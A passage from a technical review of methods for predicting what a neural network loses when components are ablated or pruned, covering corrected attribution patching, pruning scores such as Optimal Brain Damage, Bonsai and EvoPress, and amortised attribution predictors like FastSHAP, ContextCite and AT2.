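where H is now the error that the best possible common shift would remove, E is the cost of estimating that shift from a sample, and C is the error that the displaced checks would have removed. On Gemma-2-9B, the sampled median captured 96–97% of the benefit of the best shift, so E was small. Samples of 32 or 64 worked best, and 128 gave no consistent improvement.

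The sample used to compute the shift must be representative. Using the median error of the 256 largest estimates as the shift raised the overall error in eight of nine cases and nearly doubled it on the John and Mary sentences.

Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with using the same running time to measure exactly the effects with the largest estimates. The other two tasks were recalling facts and making a verb agree with its subject.

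| Model | Neurons per layer | John and Mary | Facts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17% less error | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17% | 18% | 14% |

On Gemma-2-9B, the correction helped on at least 96 of 100 prompts for each task. On Qwen3-32B, the budget covered only 1% of the neurons in a layer, and checking alone took 6 to 15 times as long to reach the same error.

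They also compared it with other corrections on 30 Gemma-2-9B prompts per task. Error here is the sum of all absolute errors as a percentage of the sum of all absolute effects. Every selective method treated 256 neurons, except checking alone, which measured as many as it could in Guided-AP's running time.

| Method | John and Mary | Facts | Agreement | Seconds per layer (John and Mary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
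| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% | 0.3 |
| Checking the largest estimates | 1.29% | 1.73% | 0.91% | 2.6 |
| AtP* with checking | 1.29% | 1.72% | 0.90% | 3.5 |
| Second-order, one step | 1.32% | 1.76% | 1.03% | 18.7 |
| Second-order, five steps | 1.31% | 1.76% | 0.93% | 169.2 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.31% | 1.76% | 0.92% | 147.1 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% | 2.7 |
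| Measuring every neuron | 0% | 0% | 0% | 125.2 |

The table weakens the case for second-order corrections of individual neurons. Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons in five steps took longer than measuring the effects of all 14,336 exactly. In a separate timing test on attention heads, one second-order calculation took as long as about 15 exact measurements run in batches.

Plain attribution patching already had less than 2% error on all three tasks, which left little to correct. Both Guided-AP and checking alone found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction mainly improves the estimates of the thousands of smaller effects. On the John and Mary sentences, Guided-AP gets the error below 1% 7.9 times faster than checking does, but on facts it doesn't get below 1%. On agreement, checking 32 neurons is enough to reach that level and takes a third of the time.

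### Guided-AP over many prompts

The error in a component's gradient estimate is often similar across prompts for the same task. The many-prompt version of Guided-AP learns these recurring errors for attention heads. For each model and task, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts, going from prompt to prompt and measuring the heads with the largest estimates first. They then tested the method on 100 new prompts, using all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B and all 784 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

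They learned two quantities for each measured head. The first is its average signed error, which they added to the head's average estimated effect over the new prompts. The second is the typical size of its error, which they used to choose which heads to measure exactly on each new prompt. The two can differ greatly. If a head's error is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, its average error is zero, so no fixed correction helps, but its estimate is off by 1 on every prompt, so the head is worth measuring exactly.

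Correcting average effects required no measurements on the new prompts. The table shows how the error changed from that of uncorrected averages.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 75% lower | 79% lower |
| Agreement | 19% lower | 25% lower |
| John and Mary | 5% higher | 52% higher |

Only the gains on facts are large enough to be statistically reliable. They depend on modelling the errors, since averaging the same measurements directly gave 6 to 15 times more error than the corrected estimates.

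The failure on Qwen2.5 probably comes from measuring each head mostly on prompts where its estimate is large, since its errors there may differ from its errors elsewhere. A correction improves an average only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the true error. If a head's true average error is −0.2, a correction of −0.3 leaves an error of 0.1, but one of −0.5 leaves 0.3. Measuring heads on randomly chosen prompts would avoid this bias but use more of the available measurements on small effects.

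Choosing what to measure helped less often. The comparison method again measured the heads with the largest estimates, with extra measurements so that it used as much compute as Guided-AP, including calibration. For a projected 10,000 prompts and 16 measurements per prompt, Guided-AP's error on the John and Mary sentences was 12% lower than the comparison method's in Qwen3-8B but 29% higher in Qwen2.5. On facts, its error was 18–20% higher, because the heads with the largest estimates already had the largest errors. With 128 measurements per prompt, its error ranged from 12% lower to 2% higher.

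Calibration also has to save more time than it takes. Where the correction of averages helps, Zhang and colleagues project that it makes up for its own running time after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. Learned selection needs between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts at the smallest budget. At 1,000 prompts, learned selection was the better option in none of their 120 comparisons, and checking more heads was better in 108. These are projections from measured running times and the errors on 100 prompts.

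### Gradients compared with correlations

A researcher could also try to predict ablation effects from ordinary runs of the network, without ablations or gradients. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested this on sparse autoencoder features in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones are active when it occurs, then ablate or amplify those features to change it.

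Correlation can be a poor predictor of an ablation's effect. Suppose two activations are equal on every natural prompt, but the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first activation gives it a large coefficient, although ablating it would change nothing. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With natural prompts, we can observe only how the output varies in the directions in which activations naturally vary, and an ablation can move them in another direction.

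One study ablated single features in four models and tested two ways of predicting whether the answer's log-probability would rise or fall. One prediction came from the gradient, and the other came from a linear probe, which regressed the output on the feature's activity at the last token.

| Model | Gradient, correct sign | Probe, correct sign | Average error of gradient relative to probe |
|---|---|---|---|
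| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 30% lower |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 12% lower |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 11% lower |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 30% lower |

The probe does worse than a coin toss partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. It predicts zero for the many features that are active only at earlier tokens, where it doesn't read them. Probes that average over positions mostly avoid this problem but still overestimate the effects of features. The gradient's advantage is also much smaller when predicting the size of an effect than when predicting its sign.

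The researchers also added multiples of a feature's direction to the activations. For small additions, the gradient's prediction matched the measured response almost perfectly. At the feature's maximum natural activity, the prediction still had the right sign in nearly all cases. At five times that level, for most features, the measured response differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size.

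### When a gradient is enough

Gradients are usually enough when components are small, the two prompts are similar, and the researcher will measure the top-ranked components anyway. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found an error of only 4.3% for neurons patched after their activation function, and adding the second-order term barely reduced it. In GPT-2 small, first-order estimates for about 2,500 autoencoder features in each of two layers had a correlation above 0.999 with the exact effects. For whole layers, exact patching is safer, and there are few enough layers that the extra compute is manageable.

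A trained correction is worthwhile when someone needs accurate values for many components. On a single prompt, 64 sampled measurements can improve thousands of estimates. Over many prompts, the correction is worthwhile only if the same errors recur across prompts and the analysis is long enough to justify the calibration. A small random set of exact measurements on new prompts can show whether the errors recur.

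None of these corrections helps with joint ablations. In the three-part network with all parts present, the gradient of the exact formula is 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. These values equal the losses from single ablations, so they also miss the interaction between A and B. That interaction appears in the second derivative for the pair, but computing second derivatives for every pair is impractical in a large network. This is also why COAR, which learns from ablations of many components at once, predicted such ablations better than its gradient baselines did.

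## Predicting what a network loses when it is pruned

Pruning permanently removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller or faster. Engineers who prune need to know the ablation effect of whatever they delete, so they built ablation predictors decades before anyone used such predictors to interpret language models. But they look for parts the network can do without, and they often retrain what is left.

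Most of the results below are perplexities, which measure how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

### Magnitude, Taylor and Optimal Brain Damage scores

The simplest pruning score for a weight w is its magnitude, |w|, and magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. This ignores how sensitive the network is to each weight. A Taylor expansion takes that into account. Deleting w changes it by −w, so the loss changes by roughly

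ΔL ≈ −g·w + ½·h·w²,

where g and h are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to w. First-order Taylor scores use |g·w|. This is the approximation behind attribution patching, applied to a weight and with zero as the replacement value.

Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla introduced Optimal Brain Damage in 1989. They noted that when training has reached a minimum of the loss, g is zero for every weight, so the first-order score is the same for every weight. Their score, or saliency, is the remaining term, ½·h·w². The table shows two weights that rank differently by magnitude and by saliency.

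| Weight | w | h | Magnitude | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Magnitude pruning deletes Q, while Optimal Brain Damage deletes P and does a fifth of the damage.

Optimal Brain Damage adds up saliencies as if weights did not interact. But deleting both P and Q adds a term k·w_P·w_Q to the damage, where k is the mixed second derivative. If k is −0.8, this term is −0.8 and the total damage is 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.4, which is less than the 1.0 from deleting Q alone.

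Magnitude is a poor guide to which weights matter in current language models. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, removed half the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. Perplexity rose more than a hundredfold when they chose the weights by magnitude, but only 30% when they used Wanda, which multiplies each weight's magnitude by the typical size of its input.

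Pruning whole heads and groups of neurons by magnitude can be worse than pruning them at random. In *CoCurve*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) removed 30% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has a perplexity of 6.4 when intact. Removing units by magnitude raised perplexity to 324.5, compared with 52.9 for removing them at random. Their own method reached 21.6, and the best alternative, the gradient-based LLM-Pruner, reached 26.6.

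CoCurve extends Optimal Brain Damage to pairs of units. It measures damage as KL divergence from the intact model's output, so the first-order term is zero even if training never reached a minimum of the loss. The researchers ablate each of 768 units once and record how the next-token logits move. The method predicts that removing two units together will do more damage than the sum of their separate effects if both move the logits in similar directions, and less if they move the logits in opposite directions. This takes 768 ablations instead of the 294,528 needed to test every pair.

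The shortcut assumes that the two movements add up when both units are missing. It would therefore estimate no interaction between A and B in the three-part network, because removing either one alone produces no movement. CoCurve partly guards against such errors by using its estimates only to propose masks, then choosing among those masks by running each pruned model on held-out text.

### Bonsai

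Kolawole, Dery and colleagues (2024), in *Everybody Prune Now*, fit a linear predictor to random ablations, as COAR does, but use it to decide what to delete. Their method, Bonsai, needs no gradients, so it can prune a 7-billion-parameter model with about 20 GB of memory, where gradient-based methods need 80 GB or more. In its usual setting it removes 5% of the model per round:

1. Score every attention head and MLP neuron with a formula adapted from Wanda.
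2. Protect the top 90% of these modules in each layer for this round.
3. Draw random masks over the other 10%, keeping higher-scoring modules more often, and pair each mask with its complement.
4. Set the ablated modules' outputs to zero and measure perplexity on 32 pieces of text.
5. Regress the results on the masks, with a penalty on large coefficients.
6. Delete the modules with the lowest coefficients and start again.

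Each round has only 200 masks for about 70,000 modules, so the regression's settings matter. Kolawole and colleagues use cross-validation to choose the settings whose predictions have the highest Kendall rank correlation with the measured results. This statistic compares how many pairs of sub-models the predictor orders correctly with how many it orders incorrectly. If three sub-models have perplexities of 10, 12 and 40, a predictor that outputs 1, 2 and 3 for them gets a perfect score. Correct ordering is enough for choosing what to delete, but it doesn't require predicting how much performance the model will lose.

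The table shows perplexity after Bonsai removed half of LLaMA-2-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.11 when intact.

| Removed per round | Masks per round | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 19.47 | 8.89 |
| 10% | 200 | 61.63 | 9.15 |
| 20% | 200 | 209.44 | 9.57 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 22.09 | 9.25 |
| 10% | 50 | Numerical failure | 9.24 |

The regression lowers perplexity considerably before retraining. With 10% removed per round, pruning by the Wanda-like score alone gave a perplexity of 405.7. Averaging that score over randomly ablated networks gave 146.6, and adding the regression gave 61.6. Small rounds also help, because each new regression is fitted to the network that remains after earlier deletions.

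Bonsai also did better than gradient-based methods on LLaMA-7B, the earlier version of the model. With half the model removed and the rest retrained, it reached a perplexity of 10.92, compared with 11.60 for LoRAPrune and 16.41 for LLM-Pruner. Kolawole and colleagues took the other methods' results from an earlier paper, and the retraining data differed, so the choice of modules may not explain the whole gap.

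### Predicting performance from a description of the pruned network

Bonsai's regression estimates performance immediately after ablation. Engineers often care more about performance after retraining, which takes far longer to measure. MetaPruning, which Zechun Liu and colleagues published in 2019, estimates performance after retraining for image classifiers. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. The hypernetwork takes a list of how many channels (filter outputs) each layer should have and generates weights for a classifier of that shape. At each training step, the researchers draw a random shape, run the generated classifier on images, and adjust the hypernetwork to reduce the classifier's errors. They can then score a candidate shape by generating its weights and measuring accuracy, without training the classifier. They choose a shape with an evolutionary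 search, which repeatedly makes small changes to the best candidates, and train a classifier of that shape from scratch. Because the hypernetwork's input is only the number of channels in each layer, MetaPruning doesn't identify which particular channels matter.

Once-for-All, by Han Cai and colleagues (2020), trains one large image classifier so that its many sub-networks, which differ in depth, width and filter size, all work without further training. It then measures the accuracy of 16,000 sub-networks and trains a small neural network to predict accuracy from a sub-network's description. The search for a good sub-network can then run without processing any images. Predicting ablation effects in an ordinary network is harder, because it was not trained to work with parts missing.

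Researchers have since trained similar predictors for pruned language models. In *Beyond Manually Designed Pruning Policies with Second-Level Performance Prediction*, Ma, Cui and Qin (2025) represent the mask for LLaMA-2-7B as a 32-by-32 grid with a row for each layer and a column for each group of attention channels. A convolutional network uses this grid to predict the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the pruned and intact models' outputs, which ranges from 0 to 1. They measured this divergence for 775 masks and held out a fifth for testing, on which the average error was below 0.0011. The predictor cut evaluation time from 98 seconds to 1.5.

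This is the smallest error reported for any predictor in this section, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers made the masks by varying the overall pruning ratio, the rule for scoring layers, and how strongly the scores affect each layer's share, so the training set usually contains masks similar to a held-out one. The divergence also rises almost linearly with the pruning ratio, so the ratio alone would predict much of it. *TraceNAS* (2026), which compared several scores on 70 pruned models, also found that the number of remaining parameters is a good indicator of general performance, though not of factual knowledge or reasoning. A fairer test of a mask predictor would use unrelated masks that all remove the same amount.

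The predictor also saves measurements only if it is used for more than one search. Ma and colleagues collect 775 measurements to train it, then use it to train an agent that proposes pruning masks, which takes only 750 evaluations (150 rounds of five).

The layer-mask network in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* learns from a broader range of masks, made up of random sets of layers of several sizes. The researchers use its predictions to estimate a Shapley value for each layer, then delete the layers with the lowest values. Removing 12 of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 layers this way gave a perplexity of 38.1 on Wikipedia text, compared with 58.1 for the best alternative. On Llama-3-8B, the method did worse than the same alternative on Wikipedia text (304.5 against 126.9) but better on web text (65.9 against 90.0). Selecting layers by their individual values also discards any interactions between layers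 that the network has learned.

### Predicting which abilities go first

A single performance figure can hide the loss of a particular ability. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty, 2025) predicts a pruned model's score on a task from its unpruned score and the pruning ratio. The average error when extrapolating was under 7% across ten models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters. The prediction doesn't use information about which parts were removed, which suggests that the amount removed accounts for much of the result.

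Wang and Bagci went further and asked whether random damage predicts what deliberate compression will take away. They damaged eight language models in four random ways: adding noise to the weights, zeroing weights, ablating neurons and removing layers. They also applied two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, and GPTQ, which stores weights with fewer bits. They tested 16 tasks in four answer formats and modelled the share of ability that survives as

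c ≈ exp(−n·h),

where h (unrelated to the second derivative above) is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task in that format. At h = 1, an ability with a fragility of 0.5 keeps 61% of its original level, and one with a fragility of 2 keeps 14%.

Fragilities measured under random damage predicted those under compression with a median correlation of 0.807. To predict accuracy, the researchers estimated h from four tasks on the compressed model and applied the formula to the other twelve. The median error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 when assuming that every ability declines equally. The error narrowly missed the 10-point limit they had set in advance, but two random draws of the same damage differ by about 12 points, so there may be little room for improvement. Fragilities taken from other model families worked almost as well as the model's own.

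The regularity didn't hold under GPTQ, where the order in which abilities failed barely agreed between models (a correlation of 0.095). It was also unreliable for tasks with long answers, such as writing code or reasoning in steps. For short answers, though, these results suggest that the choice of components mostly affects how fast a model declines and has much less effect on what it loses first.

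### Summed layer errors can misorder pruned models

Many compression methods measure the error caused by compressing each layer on its own, then choose the combination with the smallest sum. This works only if a lower sum means a better model, and *EvoPress* (Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2024) shows that it need not. It reports two pruned versions of Llama-3-8B, where the second is missing everything removed from the first and more. The second still had the better perplexity, 24.39 against 188.01. As with P and Q, but on a much larger scale, no sum of positive errors can rank these two models correctly, because each further removal increases the sum.

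They also reduced weights to an average of three bits each, letting the precision vary between layers. Choosing the precisions that minimised the sum of layer errors gave Llama-3-8B a perplexity of 29.00, compared with 12.19 when every layer used three bits. Perplexity was also worse than with uniform precision on the other two models, although Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on a set of tasks was about one point higher.

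*X-AuT* (2026) gives a small example from pruning the part of a speech-recognition model that processes sound. Removing layer 8, 6 or 5 alone gave error rates of 5.97%, 6.11% and 6.15% respectively. Removing layers 8 and 6 together, the two that did the least harm individually, gave 7.78%, while removing 5 and 6 gave 6.93%.

*Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026) offers several explanations for such reversals. The quality of the whole model can depend on a few layers, so a typical layer's error predicts it poorly. Researchers usually measure a layer's error on clean inputs, but in the compressed model, layers receive inputs that earlier layers have distorted. The form of the error matters as well as its size. Pruning sets some components to zero, while lower precision spreads small errors over all of them, and tasks differ in which kind of error they tolerate.

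The sum can be improved with a few measurements. Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, compress each weight matrix by replacing it with the product of two thinner ones. They predict the damage from keeping a share c of layer i's parameters as

Lᵢ(c) = Sᵢ(c)·αᵢ·(1 + βᵢ).

Sᵢ is the error in the matrix itself, which takes little computation to measure. The scale αᵢ comes from compressing that layer alone to a tenth of its size and measuring how much the model's output changes. The correction βᵢ is larger for early layers, because their errors pass through more of the network. The table gives perplexities with 60% of the parameters kept.

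| How the compression is divided among layers | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 33.97 | 18.00 |
| Minimising the sum of Sᵢ | 65.70 | 32.57 |
| Minimising the sum of Sᵢ·αᵢ | 27.56 | 15.58 |
| Minimising the full formula | 16.08 | 15.07 |

One measurement per layer was enough to make a harmful predictor useful, even though the prediction is still a sum. The correction for depth helped Llama far more than Qwen, so it needs fitting to each model. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) found that compression errors in GPT-2 small shrink as they pass through later layers, another reason not to assume that early errors always grow.

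EvoPress searches directly instead of using a predictor. It starts from one way of compressing the model, creates variants that compress one layer slightly more and another slightly less, and keeps the best. To save time, it tests all the variants on a little text and only the most promising ones on more. In a test with 8,008 possible ways to remove six pairs of neighbouring blocks from Llama-3-8B, it found the best one after 56 evaluations. Direct search can therefore compete well with a trained predictor when there are only a few dozen parts to choose from.

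### Why a prunable component can still be important

A component is prunable if the network can do without it once the engineer has made all other changes. This differs from having a small ablation effect, mainly because retraining can compensate for the removal. In the Bonsai table, perplexities range from 19 to numerical failure before retraining and from 8.89 to 9.57 after it, so retraining nearly erased the difference between good and bad choices of modules to prune. A component that the trained network relied on heavily is still prunable if the network can relearn its function, so success after retraining is weak evidence about what the component did.

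Redundancy has a similar effect. In the three-part network, A can be pruned as long as B stays. Gong, Zeng and colleagues tested this by removing units with low individual scores but strong predicted interactions with one another. These removals did more damage than comparable removals in 19 of 20 groups of abilities, by up to 23.7 points.

Which components can be removed also depends on how many are removed. *BOSCH* (Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2026) restricts attention heads to the most recent 1,024 tokens instead of deleting them. Its joint search restricted some heads when the target was half of all heads but left them unrestricted at higher targets, a reversal that a fixed importance score can't represent. With three quarters of Qwen3-14B's heads restricted, the model scored 83.6 on finding facts in long texts when the joint search chose the heads, and 71.6 when the best fixed ranking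 chose them.

Pruning scores usually average over general text, which hides components that matter only for rare tasks. Bonsai cut Phi-2 by 35% using ordinary web text. After retraining, the model's average on multiple-choice tests fell from 62.6 to 52.7, but its score on GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 54.8 to 6.4. Adding 8,000 such problems to the retraining data raised the GSM8K score only to 27.7. Wang and Bagci found the same bias within a single task. Compressed models tended to lose the ability to recall capital cities that appear rarely in training text before they lost common ones.

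The text used for scoring can therefore change which parts look dispensable. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues that, when removing layers, the choice of text can matter more than the search algorithm. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) compared 15 sources of text and found that one property of the text correlated with better general scores but worse scores on mathematics or code. These correlations are exploratory because they weren't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) chooses a different sub-network for each prompt instead of relying on a single average. Using 3 billion of 9 billion parameters at a time, it averaged 42.0 on coding tests, compared with 34.3 for an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model. Choosing one sub-network per task gave 40.6, so most of the benefit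 didn't require choosing one for every prompt.

Finally, pruning methods concentrate on the least important components, while interpretability researchers usually want the most important ones. Bonsai never ablates the protected 90% of modules in a round, so its regression can't show how they differ. CoCurve divides the predicted damage from removing a unit by the number of parameters this would free, so a large unit looks more dispensable than a small one whose removal does equal damage. Interpretability researchers can reuse the regression method, but they would need to ablate the components of interest with new masks, on inputs that show the behaviour they are studying.

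## Training one predictor for many inputs and behaviours

COAR needs new ablations for every image. An amortised predictor avoids this by learning from many inputs at once, but training it takes far more computation than fitting a single formula.

### When a shared predictor pays

Suppose that fitting a separate formula takes c runs of the target network per input, that training a shared predictor takes T runs, and that each later use of it takes u runs. The shared predictor has paid for itself after

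n = T / (c − u)

inputs. If fitting takes 1,000 runs, training takes 1,000,000 and later use takes none, n is 1,000. Someone with 100 inputs would spend ten times as much on the shared predictor as on separate formulas, while someone with 100,000 inputs would spend a hundredth as much.

This comparison is fair only if the two methods are equally accurate. If a separate formula fitted with 100 runs is as accurate as the shared predictor, then c is 100 and the break-even point moves to 10,000 inputs.

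Most work on amortisation has ablated parts of the input, such as words or image patches, and Li and colleagues also trained their language-model explainers on input ablations. The same mathematics applies to ablating components, but only experiments on components can show whether the predictions are as accurate.

### Learning Shapley values without labels

KernelSHAP finds the Shapley values for one input by solving a weighted regression on masks. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a neural network, called the explainer, to output the solution for any input in a single forward pass. Training minimises the regression error directly, so it doesn't require precomputed Shapley values.

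Write φᵢ(z; θ) for the score that an explainer with weights θ gives to part i of input z, and v_z(K) for the target network's output on z when only the parts in K remain. Training minimises the average of

( v_z(K) − v_z(∅) − Σ_{i∈K} φᵢ(z; θ) )²

over many inputs and masks. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick an input z and draw a few masks K, with probabilities proportional to the Shapley weights μ(K).
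2. Run the target network on z under each mask.
3. Run the explainer once on the intact z, then shift all its scores by the same amount so that they add up to the difference between the full and the empty mask.
4. Adjust θ to reduce the squared error.

For each input, the scores that minimise this error are the Shapley values, so a flexible enough explainer trained on enough inputs and masks will approach them.

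The training error does not fall to zero even when the scores are correct. In the three-part network with output 4·(A or B) + C, the correct scores leave an average squared error of 2.67 over the six masks that are neither full nor empty. This error comes from the interaction between A and B, so the training error alone is a poor measure of the explainer's accuracy. Measuring that accuracy requires comparing the explainer's scores with near-exact Shapley values on at least a few inputs.

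Based on the running times in *FastSHAP*, training the explainer saves time over running KernelSHAP on each image after about 1,530 images from CIFAR-10 or about 135 from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

### Learning from noisy labels

A more familiar approach is to estimate the Shapley values for some inputs and train a network to reproduce them. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) does this for text classifiers. Computing precise values takes a lot of computation, particularly for long texts, which need more masks. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows that training on rough values can be enough if they are right on average.

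Suppose the true score is 2 for a group of very similar inputs, but each label is either 0 or 4 with equal probability. If the network outputs g for all of them, its expected squared error is

½·g² + ½·(4 − g)² = (g − 2)² + 4.

The best output is 2, although no label is 2. The noise adds 4 to the error whatever the network outputs, so it doesn't change which output is best. If the labels are instead 1 or 5, the error is (g − 3)² + 4 and the network learns to output 3. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this bias of 1.

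In general, the expected error splits in the same way, into the squared distance from the average label plus the variance of the labels. Noise still slows training. For a linear predictor, Covert and colleagues prove an upper bound on the excess error that rises with the label variance and shrinks in proportion to 1/(T + 1) after T training steps.

They tested the idea on an image transformer that classifies Imagenette photographs, dividing each photograph into 196 patches. They labelled the training images by running KernelSHAP with only 512 masks per image. To check the results, they ran KernelSHAP with a million masks on 100 images. The trained predictor had about the same squared error as KernelSHAP with 20,000 masks, roughly 40 times the number used for each label. The predictor also worked well on images outside the training set.

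Another test gave KernelSHAP and the predictor the same total computation. KernelSHAP used 2,440 masks per image, while the predictor learned from labels made with 2,257 masks per image and used the remaining computation for training. The predictor had the lower error for every dataset size tested, from 250 to 10,000 images. Training takes little computation compared with labelling, since one pass through the training images is equivalent to about 3.65 extra masks per image. Training a predictor can therefore help even after a researcher has measured every input, because it removes some of the noise in the measurements.

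The clearest evidence on bias comes from SGD-Shapley, which estimates Shapley values by gradient descent and is known to be biased. Of the three methods Covert and colleagues compared, it often had the lowest squared error. Yet a predictor trained with its estimates as labels was less accurate than those labels on all four measures, whereas predictors trained on labels from either of the other methods improved on their labels. For training, labels with large random errors are therefore better than labels with smaller but systematic errors.

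Anyone training a similar predictor for components would get safer labels from ordinary regression on random masks than from attribution patching or the Lasso. Attribution patching takes very little computation, but many of its errors on a given prompt share a sign, and a predictor trained on its estimates would learn those errors. The Lasso also gives biased labels, because its penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero.

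Training can also be difficult when the labels are much larger for some inputs than for others. Covert and colleagues also predicted Banzhaf values, which average a part's contribution over all masks with equal weight. A linear regression's coefficients approach these values when each part has an even chance of removal. Most images had very small Banzhaf values and a few had large ones, so the large ones dominated the squared error. The predictor had a lower squared error than its labels but ranked the patches within an image less accurately. The researchers then tried scaling every image's values to the same overall size before training. COAR's coefficients could cause the same problem if their size varies as much between inputs.

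Amortisation can also help more when there are more inputs. When the researchers predicted how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy, it helped little with 250 examples but considerably with 10,000. On CIFAR-10, rough estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with near-exact values, and the predictor trained on those estimates reached 0.81.

With equal computation, this approach and FastSHAP had similar errors, and both were far more accurate than KernelSHAP run separately on each image. FastSHAP was slightly more accurate at the largest compute budget. Training on labels is simpler to set up and works with any unbiased estimate, including estimates of quantities other than Shapley values.

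### From ContextCite to AT2

A language model often answers a question from documents in its prompt, called the context. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that uses regression on random masks to estimate which parts of the context led the model to write a particular sentence. The method removes each sentence of the context with a probability of one half, measures how likely the model still is to write the same response, and repeats this 32 to 256 times. It then fits a Lasso to the results, using the logit of the response's probability p, log(p/(1 − p)), as the output measure.

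In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed only 32 ablations because two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. Across three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat gradients, the model's attention to each sentence averaged over all heads, and removing sentences one at a time. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

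ContextCite has to repeat the ablations for every response. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Mądry replace the separate formulas with a shared predictor called AT2. It uses attention after all, but learns how much to rely on each head:

1. Collect 2,000 examples, each with a prompt and the model's response.
2. For each example, remove random halves of the context tokens 32 times and measure the probability of a sentence from the response.
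3. Record how much attention each head pays to each context token while the model writes that sentence.
4. Give each token a score, which is the sum over heads of θₕ times the attention from head h, where θₕ is a coefficient to be learned.
5. Predict the result of each ablation by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain, and adjust the coefficients until predictions and measurements correlate as closely as possible.

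AT2 scores the context of a new response using only the attention weights for that response and the learned coefficients. The example below has two heads, with coefficients of 3 and 0.5.

| | Attention from head 1 | Attention from head 2 | Average attention | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage P | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.55 |
| Passage Q | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Average attention ranks Q first. If the ablations in training showed that head 1 is the better guide, AT2 will rank P first.

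The researchers tested AT2 on summaries, question answering and reasoning problems, with three models of up to 8 billion parameters. It was about as accurate as separate formulas fitted with many ablations, and consistently more accurate than average attention or gradients. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

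Training AT2 takes 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the attention weights have to be recomputed. Including training, AT2 uses less total compute than ContextCite after about 2,000 responses if ContextCite runs 32 ablations per response, or after about 250 if it runs 256.

AT2 predicts the effect of ablating inputs, not components. It bases its predictions on the attention heads' attention and never ablates a head. A large coefficient means that a head's attention is a good indicator of which passages matter, but ablating that head might change nothing, for example if other heads carry the same information.

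AT2 also has limits as a predictor of input ablations. It is trained only for correlation, so, like COAR, it may rank ablations well without predicting how far the output will fall. Its score for a set of passages is a plain sum, so it can't capture the redundancy between two passages that each contain the answer. Attention also reflects words the model could have written but didn't. If "cat" and "dog" were almost equally likely, the heads will probably attend to the evidence for both, even though the model wrote only one.

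### MechRL

Khadka's MechRL works on components, but it learns to search for a circuit rather than to predict the effect of each ablation. It uses reinforcement learning to train a policy, a neural network that selects the next action, by making actions that led to high rewards more likely. The policy starts with 3,000 candidate edges of GPT-2 small and removes edges step by step.

At each step, the policy receives the following information, called the state:

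- 16 numbers for each candidate edge, including a gradient-based importance score, the edge's rank by that score, and the layers and types of the two components it connects;
- seven numbers for each component, such as its layer and how many candidate edges leave it;
- a mask showing which edges remain;
- six numbers on overall progress, such as the circuit's current faithfulness and the share of edges left.

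It can then stop, remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, or remove all the remaining outgoing edges of one component. It can't restore an edge. After each removal, the system patches the removed edges with activations from a corrupted prompt and runs GPT-2 small once to measure the new faithfulness f. f is 1 if the circuit's predictions match the full network's and 0 if they are no better than with every edge removed.

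The reward is the change in

Φ = (1 − k/3,000) − 5·max(0, τ − f),

where k is the number of edges left and τ is the faithfulness of the full set of candidates. Removing 30 edges raises the first term by 0.01. If faithfulness is already at or below τ, a further drop of 0.002 cancels that gain, so the policy should remove edges only while they make almost no difference.

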